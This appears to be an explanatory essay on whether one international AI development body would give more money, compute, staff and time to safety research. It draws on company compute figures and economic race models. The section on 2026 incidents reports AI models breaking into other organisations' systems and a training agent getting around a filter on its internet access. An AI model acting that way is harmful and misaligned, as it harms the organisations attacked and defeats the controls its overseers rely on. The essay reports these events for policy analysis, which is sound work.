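# Resource allocation to safety research under a single international AI development body

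## The claim and the terms it uses

A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and compete to do it first. Some researchers and policy writers would replace this competition with one organisation that many countries run together. The idea is often called "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that a group of governments funds. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, sketches one version in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, and the philosopher William MacAskill another in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026).

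Supporters of a single international AI development body have several reasons for wanting one, including better protection against theft and a fairer division of the benefits. They also argue that developers who race each other put most of their resources into speed and duplicate each other's work. With no rival to beat and no duplicate work to fund, they say, a single body could put more money, computing power, staff and time into making AI safe and preparing society for it.

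### The body and its alternative

A *single international body* here means an organisation that develops advanced AI on behalf of its members, with several governments overseeing it. The word "develops" excludes many proposed institutions. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) lists safety research as one possible function of an international institution, alongside building consensus about risks and auditing developers for compliance. OpenAI's leaders asked in June 2026 for an international organisation that could slow development, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Such an organisation would oversee developers but would not own their chips or employ their staff, so it could not itself reallocate either.

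*Exclusivity* is a separate property, meaning that nobody outside the body may develop AI above a stated level. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose its strictest form in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Only their consortium would be allowed to train models above a set amount of computing power, and its member states would work to stop larger training runs everywhere else. They set the limit in terms of computing power because chips are physical objects, which makes them easier to detect than data or algorithms.

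A body can also be non-exclusive. Chatham House, the London policy institute, describes a CERN for AI that might broker access to leading systems so that researchers can compare their safety, which presupposes that other developers keep building them. In an intermediate version, the body's rule binds only the member states. An *outside rival* is any developer that the rule does not bind and that keeps competing with the body.

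The alternative is *competitive development*, in which several companies or states build advanced AI and each tries to arrive first. Unlike some other definitions, this one leaves open whether safety suffers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines "competitive dynamics" as a race for advantage that raises the risk of unsafe releases. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define a "race to the bottom" as competition that drives developers to cut safety precautions. Using either definition here would assume the first step of the argument, that competition makes development less safe.

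*Race pressure* is the private gain from moving faster that exists only because a rival might arrive first. Developers also have other reasons to hurry, such as customers who pay for better products and governments that want new medicines sooner. These reasons would exist even without rivals, so they do not count as race pressure.

The argument's conclusion also depends on which alternative the body is compared with. Forethought compares an international project with a purely American government project, a United Nations project, and regulated private companies. A body could do more for safety than competing companies would and still do less than one of these alternatives.

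### Safety research and preparedness research

*Capability research* makes AI systems more powerful. *Safety research* makes them less likely to cause serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to behave as people intend), testing systems for dangerous abilities and monitoring them in use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, describes the aim as making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful".

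Safety research and capabilities research overlap. Hausenloy and colleagues give an example from their plan. Their consortium might look for ways to get a given level of ability from a smaller opaque model, since a smaller model is easier to control. If the method leaked, somebody could apply it to the largest models and make them much more capable. An accountant could justify recording the project as either kind of research, and that choice would make the developer's safety record look better or worse.

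*Preparedness research* readies institutions and society for dangerous AI capabilities. It covers threat assessment, cyber and biological defence, and emergency planning, and need not involve changing an AI system. Bengio and colleagues list measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA to block sales of dangerous sequences, stockpiling vaccines and antibiotics, and keeping offline backups so that victims of a cyberattack can rebuild their systems without paying a ransom. Preparedness research examines which of these measures are needed and whether they work. For example, *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) used data on Australia to assess how well the country could cope with the misuse of advanced AI for cyber, chemical or biological attacks.

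Casper and colleagues count much of this preparedness work as a branch of safety research, which they call "societal resilience", and leave policy research out of their agenda. A developer can do safety research in-house with its own models, but preparedness also needs hospitals, network operators and public authorities. A body could therefore fund safety research generously and neglect preparedness, which is a practical reason to keep the two separate when discussing budgets.

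### What can move, and what only delay can make

Three resources can move from one use to another. Money is the easiest to move, at least in principle, but it helps safety only once it is spent.

Computing power means chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity they run on. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, an economic model of competing AI companies, divides it among three uses: serving customers, capability research and safety research. Since all three draw on the same chips, the shares add up to one:

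*i* + *x* + *s* = 1

Here *i* is the share of computing power that serves customers, *x* is the *research share* (the share that goes to capability research) and *s* is the *safety share*. A smaller *x* does not guarantee a larger *s*. A company that cuts its research share from 0.5 to 0.4 frees a tenth of its computing power, and it may well rent all of it to customers.

Skilled people are the third resource, and probably the hardest to move, because a good chip designer does not become a good alignment researcher just by being reassigned. They are also spread across developers. Brundage points out that the best safety engineer in the world currently helps only one project, which may not be the one with the most advanced systems. To address this, he proposes *pooling*, which means putting the money, computing power, staff or findings of several developers under one management.

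The safety share is the fraction of a developer's money, computing power or staff that goes to safety research. These three figures can differ a lot, so a safety share is hard to interpret unless we know which resource it measures. For example, a company might employ a tenth of its researchers on safety and give them a hundredth of its chips.

Time is also a resource, but managers cannot transfer it between departments, and a developer gains it only by slowing down. Each month of delay before a dangerous capability exists gives researchers another month to study existing systems and governments another month to prepare. OpenAI based its request for an international organisation on this idea of slowing development "so societal resilience, safety, and alignment can keep pace", as quoted by Gizmodo.

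Delay helps safety research only if somebody does safety research during it. Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), distinguishes two kinds of pause, which could last equally long. In one, the developer uses all its computing power to serve customers, and safety research stops along with capability research. In the other, the developer moves the chips it had used for capability research to safety research.

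### Share, total and time

"More resources for safety" can mean a larger safety share, more safety spending in total, or more time in which to do the work. One of these can easily increase without the others. Suppose three companies each spend 100 units of money a year on AI and each give 4 per cent of it to safety research. Together they spend 12 a year on safety. At their present pace they will reach some dangerous capability in two years, after spending 24 on safety. If a single body replaced them, the effect on safety resources would depend on how large a budget its members gave it and how fast it developed AI.

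| Arrangement | Yearly budget | Safety share (of money) | Safety spending per year | Years until the capability | Safety spending by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three competitors | 300 | 4% | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| Smaller, slower body | 150 | 6% | 9 | 4 | 36 |
| Faster body | 300 | 6% | 18 | 1 | 18 |
| Larger body | 600 | 3% | 18 | 2 | 36 |

The smaller body's members have withdrawn half the old budget. The body devotes a higher share of its budget to safety than the competitors do, but spends less on safety per year. Because it moves slowly, it still spends 50% more on safety in total before the dangerous capability arrives. The faster body's safety share and yearly safety spending are both 50% higher than the competitors', but it reaches the capability in one year instead of two, so it spends 25% less on safety research by then. The larger body has the lowest safety share in the table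 but spends more on safety than the competitors do, both per year and in total.

Different columns suit different purposes. Spending matters most if safety research consists of many jobs that teams can do side by side. Years matter more if each experiment has to wait for the result of the one before, since twelve teams cannot finish a year-long study in a month.

The total must also include safety research done outside the body. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) suggests that an international project could channel significant resources into safety research, but warns that leading companies might then do less of their own. If a non-exclusive body adds 10 units of safety spending and the companies around it cut theirs by 12, the body's accounts will show an increase even though the world's total has fallen by 2.

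### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. Competition draws resources away from safety.
2. A single body removes that pressure.
3. Pooling frees resources that competitors had spent on duplicating each other's work.
4. Those who run the body spend the freed resources on safety and preparedness research.
5. The extra spending makes AI safer.

Premises 1 and 2 together describe what a single body gains by ending the race. Premise 3 describes what it gains by ending duplication, and could be true even if racing had never reduced safety. Either gain leads to more resources for safety research only if premise 4 also holds. The first four premises are enough to conclude that safety research would receive more resources, but the conclusion that AI would be safer also requires premise 5. The following sections examine the premises one at a time, because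 most of them could be false even if the others are true.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) asserts premise 1 in two forms, that a race would shorten the time available for work on alignment and that it would divert resources from safety research. Either could be true without the other, but if both are false, ending the race would free no time or resources for safety, and the argument would have to rest on the savings from pooling. Someone can also accept premise 1 without wanting a merger. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) starts from much the same worry and suggests that companies coordinate on safety research while remaining separate.

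Premise 2 fails if the body still has someone to race. *Taking control* (2023), which argues for the same consortium as Hausenloy and colleagues, states that a worldwide cap on computing power would let the consortium do its research without getting locked into a race. Without the cap, a body with a strong outside rival could become just another competitor, though a larger one, and Premise 1 would be unaffected.

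Premise 3 fails if the competitors were doing different things, or if running a joint organisation costs as much as the merger saves. Companies can also duplicate safety research, which budget totals don't show. Suppose that each of the three companies in the example spends 2 of its 4 units on building the same set of tests. Their 12 units a year then produce only 8 units' worth of distinct work. The smaller body spends 9 units and repeats nothing, so it produces 9 units' worth, which is more safety work for a quarter less spending.

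Premise 4 is about what people decide, and it can be false even if the first three are true. Managers could put the freed chips into larger training runs, or the members could ask for their money back. Two kinds of rule might bind them. An *earmark* reserves part of a budget for a stated purpose. A *gate* stops work at a stated point until it meets a safety condition. An earmark secures spending but doesn't limit the speed of capability research, while a gate can delay that research for a year without adding to the safety budget.

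Premise 5 can fail even when all the earlier premises hold. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that nobody yet has the technical ability to build AI safely, and that an international team of alchemists can no more turn lead into gold than one alchemist can. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the main bottleneck in AI safety is enforcement and political will, and that more research would not supply either. On both views, a body could triple its safety budget without much reducing the danger.

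## What safety research receives from competing developers

Premise 1 compares safety research under competition with safety research without it. Only the competitive situation exists, so any figures must come from it. Companies publish few, and most of the public numbers cover a single resource at a single company or the budget of one grant programme.

### Computing power at Anthropic

The most specific figure comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In September 2026 it released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how it allocates computing power, among other topics. During one week in July, about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research and development (R&D) went to safety work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres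 mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) dates the week to 13 to 20 July and says Anthropic counted work such as alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluation tests as safety. Anthropic measured the computing power and classified the work itself.

The 6 per cent is a fraction of the computing power used for R&D, which excludes the chips that serve customers. In the notation of the previous section, it is roughly *s*/(*x* + *s*), so *s*, the safety share of all computing power, must be smaller. If half of Anthropic's chips served customers that week, *s* was about 3 per cent.

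Anthropic also gave a figure of 12 per cent, for R&D computing power that AI agents direct. Bloomberg's report of the release, Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, merges the two into a range of 6 to 12 per cent of the company's computing resources, which makes 12 per cent look like an upper estimate of the same quantity. It describes a different and probably smaller pool. Suppose agents direct a fraction *a* of R&D computing power, and that the 6 per cent total includes their work. The safety share *r* of the remaining R&D is then

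*r* = (0.06 − 0.12*a*) / (1 − *a*)

If agents direct a quarter of the R&D, *r* is 4 per cent. So safety receives a smaller share than average of the R&D that agents do not direct, which probably includes the largest training runs.

Business Today reports that Anthropic calls its estimates conservative and cautions that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips. The caveat is fair, since an interpretability team may spend months thinking about one small model, while a single large training run occupies a data centre. A few days before the measurements came out, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks. That could be true of its staff, even if it is hard to reconcile with safety's 6 per cent share of its R&D chips.

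In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, puts Anthropic's spending on computing power and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. If every chip had gone to R&D, the 6 per cent share would have been worth just under $600 million for the quarter. If half of the chips had served customers, it would have been worth just under $300 million. These are rough conversions from one week's reading, but they give the order of magnitude.

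The growth in Anthropic's computing power also complicates the case for a single body. If the share devoted to safety stayed constant, Anthropic's safety computing power would quadruple every year along with its total. The money for that growth comes largely from the commercial competition that a single body is meant to end. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, and computing costs equal to 55 per cent of it. A body that withdrew from that market would need members willing to pay similar sums, or it would have to raise the safety share substantially just to match what competitors already spend on safety.

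Business Today adds that Anthropic suggested other companies publish similar measurements, while conceding that no standard method exists. Until other companies do so, outsiders cannot tell whether 6 per cent is typical. Anthropic chose to report computing power partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every job its chips run, sort the jobs into capability work and everything else, and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen argue that a company determined to cheat could defeat this basic method, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

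An error of that size would hardly matter for the change they want to verify, which in their example is a fall in capability research from 66 per cent of a company's computing power to 20 per cent. It could matter a great deal for a safety share below 10 per cent, because the error might be as large as the share itself. The safety share of computing power is therefore better for showing large differences between developers than small improvements at one of them.

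### Staff, public institutes and philanthropy

Estimates of how many people work on AI safety come mostly from outside the developers. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese added up his staff estimates for each organisation he could find. He counted about 600 people working full time on technical AI safety and 500 on related work such as governance, up from a total of about 400 in 2022. Such a count depends on guesses about teams inside large companies, where the same engineer may work on both safety and products. Even twice that number would be small compared with the workforce of one large technology company.

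Public institutes and charitable funders work with much smaller sums than the companies. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, began as a taskforce in 2023 with £100 million. In July 2025 it and several partners announced the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside research. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, planned to spend about $40 million on technical safety research through a February 2025 call for proposals. These sums cover particular programmes, not the whole field. If You's quarterly estimate is spread evenly, Anthropic alone now spends roughly $100 million a day on computing power, more than twice the planned total for Open Philanthropy's grant round.

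Grants support more research than this comparison implies because they pay mainly for people, and an outside researcher can study a finished model without paying to train it. But grants cannot fund many experiments at the scale on which companies work. A researcher who wants to know whether a safety method still works in the largest models needs a company's chips or permission.

Philanthropy could grow greatly as AI companies list their shares. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reports that Anthropic has said it will commit 5 per cent of its shares to a public benefit fund if stockholders approve. That stake would be worth about $65 billion at the end-of-November valuation of about $1.3 trillion given in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic has said little about what the fund will support,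 and the example it gave was the effect of AI on workers, so none of this money can yet be counted as funding for safety or preparedness research.

### OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge

A company can also promise a share of its resources to safety research in advance. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, to be led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20 per cent of the computing power it had already secured to the effort over those four years.

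The words "to date" made the promise smaller than it sounded, because they tied it to OpenAI's stock of chips in mid-2023, which was about to grow very fast. By You's estimate, OpenAI's spending on computing power has risen threefold a year. If the computing power itself grew at that rate, 20 per cent of the 2023 stock would be less than 7 per cent of the total after one year and about 2 per cent after two. (Chips that OpenAI had ordered but not received would slow the decline at first.) The announcement also set no yearly timetable, so OpenAI could have put off most of the allocation to the fourth year and still kept its promise.

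Superalignment lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and spread its work among other groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (2024) cites about half a dozen unnamed people who said that the team never received anything close to 20 per cent and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Leike's public account supports the claim of a shortage, but the claim about its size rests on the unnamed sources.

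OpenAI's Superalignment team was in a strong position for a safety team, with a published compute commitment and a co-founder in charge, yet it still had to request chips like any other department. Nobody outside the company could inspect or enforce the allocation. This broken promise is good reason to give little weight to pledges without published accounts of the resources delivered, though it does not prove that every voluntary earmark will fail.

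Leike's complaint is weaker evidence that competition was to blame, because it was about products, and customer demand for products is different from pressure to race other developers. A single body that sold AI services to fund itself could therefore refuse its safety team's requests for the same reason, even if it had no competitors.

### How much people have asked for

The best-known target, at least one third of AI R&D budgets, is higher than OpenAI's. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Science, 2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to give that share to safety and ethical use. They reasoned that companies were spending heavily on capability while safety accounted for only an estimated 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications, and that larger models would not solve the open problems by themselves.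 Researchers still could not reliably tell whether a model was honest, see why it behaved as it did, or test it for every dangerous ability. Bengio and his colleagues expected these gaps to matter more as systems acted with less supervision.

Anthropic's 6 per cent is less than a fifth of that target, but the two figures measure different things. The target covers spending, including salaries, on both safety and ethical use. The one third is based on a judgement that safety deserves funding on a scale comparable to capability, not on a calculation of how much safety a further dollar would buy, and a quarter or a half would reflect nearly the same judgement.

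*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a more recent post by the forum user ptd (2026), calls on companies to commit a quarter of their computing power to safety before models score 205 on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, scores 169. The 25 per cent figure comes from nuclear power, where safety accounts for 20 to 30 per cent of a plant's capital cost on the low estimates that ptd cites. The analogy is loose because nuclear operators spend that money on containment buildings and backup cooling that engineers already know how to build, whereas much of an AI safety budget would go on working out which safeguards to build.

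### What moved after the incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nine days later Anthropic said that a review of 141,000 test runs had found that its own models had hacked three organisations, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports. The incidents gave both companies a strong reason to shift resources towards safety while they were still competing.

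OpenAI and Anthropic first paused some of their training. In *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026), Axios reported a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) that prepares OpenAI's latest models for release. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. GPT-6 Astra began to reach customers less than a week later. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it paused its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks.

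OpenAI paused work again in September, after an agent in training got around a filter on its internet access. This time it halted other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The company set no end date and said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards. By the end of the month it had also halted the rollout of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

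Stopping a training run frees chips, but these announcements do not establish how many of those chips went to safety research. Some work during a pause will have been safety work, since engineers had to build the new controls before training could restart. As evidence on premise 1, the pauses show that competitors will give up time after a serious failure, but they are much weaker evidence about the share of resources that goes to safety.

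The clearest reallocation came on 30 November, when Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Dozens of technical employees had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others were to follow, including some senior technical leaders. Most of the first group came from teams that train models or run them for users. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to show that taking computing power from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged, whereas taking it from capability research also delays them and gives safety knowledge more time to build up. Something similar should hold for engineers, and Anthropic took them from both kinds of work.

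It is harder to judge how much of this is safety *research*. Mathur also describes restricted computing clusters to protect the company's models from theft, more than 18,000 security flaws found and fixed, and a programme to replace outside software with Anthropic's own. Such work makes accidents and theft less likely, but it also protects a company's most valuable property, so a firm with no interest in alignment might well pay for it. The 6 per cent reading doesn't settle the question, because it covers a week that ended before Anthropic disclosed its own incidents. A second reading in early 2027 would show whether the safety share of computing power had shifted along with the staff.

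Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay, whereas the August pauses were emergency responses. The delay came four months after the first disclosures and included reassigning engineers, which counts against the view that competitors react only for a few weeks. But Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he presents the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic can move the engineers back whenever it chooses, just as OpenAI could refuse its safety team's requests.

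In October, three OpenAI researchers said the company had fired them, and wrote that fear and unclear rules were holding back safety work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026). David Robinson, a leader of OpenAI's safety team, had recently resigned and warned that companies now measure the time between model generations in weeks. The researchers' account is one side of a dispute, and a handful of departures is weak evidence about total staffing. Still, a company can lose experienced safety staff while it is pausing training and citing safety as the reason.

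Anthropic's delay also shows that a competitor can use part of its lead for safety without waiting for an agreement. In October the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the company's stock market prospectus, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), that it would not slow down alone, beyond admitting outside evaluators. A month later it slowed down alone, by six weeks. Amodei called that substantial in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies and Chinese models trail by six to twelve months. However, two six-week delays would use up a three-month lead.

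## Why competing developers favour speed

Anthropic's delay let any rival that kept working gain six weeks on it. A developer that expects this has a reason to skip the delay, and if its rivals reason the same way, all of them move faster than any of them would like. Several economists and AI researchers have modelled this formally. Their models show what must be true for competition to cause developers to neglect safety, but they can't measure how much real companies neglect it.

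### Precautions that cost time

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of precautions *s* from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions take time, so a team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

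A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how able anybody is, itself included, and that one team considers cutting its precautions by a small amount *ε*. The cut raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. The cut also makes disaster more likely, but only if this team wins, which happens one time in *n*, so it loses *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

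*s* = *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. Every team would prefer a race in which all of them took more care, but none can bring that about alone.

The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with *µ* set to 2, which makes the gap between the best and worst possible teams worth twice as much as abandoning all precautions. With five teams at full enmity, for example, *s* is 2/5 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent.

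| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if no team knows any ability | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 32% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Having fewer teams and less enmity both reduce the risk in this model, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge. But a merger can also increase enmity between the teams that remain. If three developers with enmity of 0.5 became two blocs with enmity of 1, the risk would rise from 32 to 42 per cent when all teams know each other's ability, and from 25 to 33 per cent when each knows only its own. An international body that leaves one hostile rival outside it could therefore carry more risk than the competition it replaced.

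Having fewer teams can also slightly increase the risk, even if enmity stays the same. When *µ* is raised to 4, enmity stays at 0.5 and each team knows only its own ability, the risk is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

In the model, a single team wins whatever it does, so it takes complete precautions and the risk is zero. This result follows directly from the model's assumptions, so it supports a single body less strongly than it appears to. The model leaves out customers, investors and ministers who might also push for speed, so race pressure is the only reason to hurry. It also assumes that complete precautions always work (premise 5).

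Enmity can fall without a merger. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models a race in which every developer promises to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. The promise narrows the gap between winning and losing, which has the same effect as lowering *e*. In the most favourable case, where developers value the donations as highly as their own profits, giving away half the prize halves the enmity. For five teams that know each other's abilities, this lowers the risk in the table from 67 to 45 per cent. The promise works only if developers believe the winner will pay, and a company with the world's most powerful AI might be hard to sue.

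The true size of *e* depends on how much a developer loses by coming second. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether the race is winner-takes-all, because aligning the first human-level system would still leave its owner exposed to other dangers, such as misuse. That may well be right, but developers who believe the winner takes all will race hard even if they are wrong. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats company leaders as broadly rational people who think that winning means deciding humanity's future.

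### One pool of resources, split among more firms

In Armstrong's model, precautions directly slow development. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) is closer to the question of budgets because it models each firm as dividing scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI.

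Their main result is that when more firms share the same total industry resources, which they call fragmentation, more of the total goes to speed and a catastrophe becomes more likely once AGI arrives.

In a simplified example, an industry spends 100 units on speed, and each firm's chance of being first equals its share of that spending. One extra unit raises a firm's chance by about half a percentage point if there are two equal firms, and by about nine-tenths of a point if there are ten. Safety spending also becomes less attractive with more firms, because a firm's own precautions matter only if it wins, and its chance of winning falls from one in two to one in ten.

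Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size beyond which firms stop expecting to gain from AGI and start expecting to lose, because so many rivals have raised the risk. The firms keep racing anyway. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

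To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, and that a catastrophe is worth −150 to every firm. Two equal firms that run a 20 per cent risk can each expect 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 150 = 10. Four equal firms that run a 30 per cent risk can each expect 0.7 × 25 − 0.3 × 150 = −27.5, so all four would be better off if nobody built AGI. But if one firm's leaving would lower the risk only to 25 per cent, that firm will stay, because by leaving it would give up its chance at the prize and still face most of the risk. It could then expect −0.25 × 150 = −37.5.

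More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They also lower the risk of catastrophe if the number of firms is below the critical size, but raise it if the number is above. The reason is probably impatience. Firms that expect to gain from AGI want it soon, and when they are richer they can spend more on safety and still get it soon. Firms that expect to lose from AGI have a reason to delay it, but one firm's restraint delays it very little when its rivals are rich.

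Limiting computing power, for example by capping chips, might make a crowded race safer but a race between two firms more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors, then supporting those that remain so that they have the resources for both safety and capability. A single international body would be the extreme case of this approach.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that several less drastic measures can also help in some environments. One is a way for a firm to commit credibly to slower, safer development, which leads its rivals to slow down too. Another is a cautious public developer that competes with the private ones. Despite the result about fragmentation, adding this competitor can make the race safer, because private firms fear losing to a careful rival less than losing to a reckless one and so have less reason to rush. A non-exclusive international body could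 play this part if the companies believed that it would stay careful and that it had some chance of winning.

The model could also explain why company leaders ask for regulation while they spend billions on speed. Each may want to slow down only if the others must do so too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, note a less flattering interpretation from critics of government intervention, who warn that intervention could mainly protect the profits of the leading companies. Both motives could be at work in the same company, and its public statements aren't enough to tell them apart.

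### Releasing too early, or waiting for somebody else

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that can each release a product now or test it first and release it later. If a product is unsafe, the firm pays for part of the damage. A firm that releases early with a product that proves safe keeps more than half of the market when its rival arrives.

Suppose that both firms use the same underlying technology, that it has a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe, and that testing would always reveal the problem. A safe product earns 1 in each of two periods, and an unsafe one costs its maker 10. Releasing without testing is a bad bet on its own terms, since it earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1 in the first period. But suppose that the early firm keeps 80 per cent of the market afterwards. The payoffs over both periods, for each firm, are then:

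| | Rival tests first | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests first | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Firm releases now | 0.62 | 0.40 |

Each firm does better by releasing now, whatever its rival does, so both release an untested product and earn 0.40 each. If both had tested first, each would have earned 0.45.

Choi and colleagues find that competing firms can also wait too long to release. If tests are poor and the two technologies are alike, each firm can learn whether its own product is safe from its rival's release. Each then prefers to let the other go first, and there can be fewer early releases than would maximise the firms' joint profits. As the chance of an unsafe product rises, the firms move from releasing too early to waiting too long. At very high risk, both test first and release later only if the test finds no problem, as they would if they decided jointly.

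So competition does not always favour speed, even between two selfish firms. But the firms that wait too long are waiting to see whether another firm's release harms the public, not using the time to solve the safety problem. Choi and colleagues also assume that a firm can prevent further harm by withdrawing an unsafe product, which is reasonable for a faulty chatbot but not for an AI system that has escaped its developer's control.

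Their analysis of a firm with no rivals is even more relevant to a single body. The firm still releases products too readily if it pays for too little of the damage. Suppose society's losses from an unsafe product are 100 times the firm's profit for one period, but the firm would pay only 5 times that profit. Consumers gain 4 times that profit from a safe product, and testing catches 80 per cent of problems. If later profits count as much as early ones, the firm skips testing whenever it thinks the chance of an unsafe product is below 20 per cent. The best threshold for society is about 6 per cent. Ending the race would not close this gap, because the firm would still pay for only part of the harm. Governments running an international body might take more of the harm into account than a company does, but they might also ignore harm to countries that had not joined.

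### When rivals can slow down together

In the models of Armstrong and of Bueno de Mesquita, every developer makes one choice and cannot react to the others. Real companies watch each other for years, so Fudenberg and Koh let two firms choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) and change it at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle. Once it goes further, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike at any time, and the risk stays the same or rises as the gap widens.

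A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate *α* and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate *β*. If both race, their profits grow at *α* − *β*. If both stay level with safety knowledge, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, profits grow at only *g*(*α* − *β*). What happens depends on how these rates compare with the *effective hazard*, a single figure that summarises the danger of racing:

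- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing pays better even when both firms could agree to pace, so pacing cannot last.
- If the hazard is between that figure and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and pacing can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.
- If the hazard is above (1 − *g*)*α*, constant racing cannot last, because a firm in the lead gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does.

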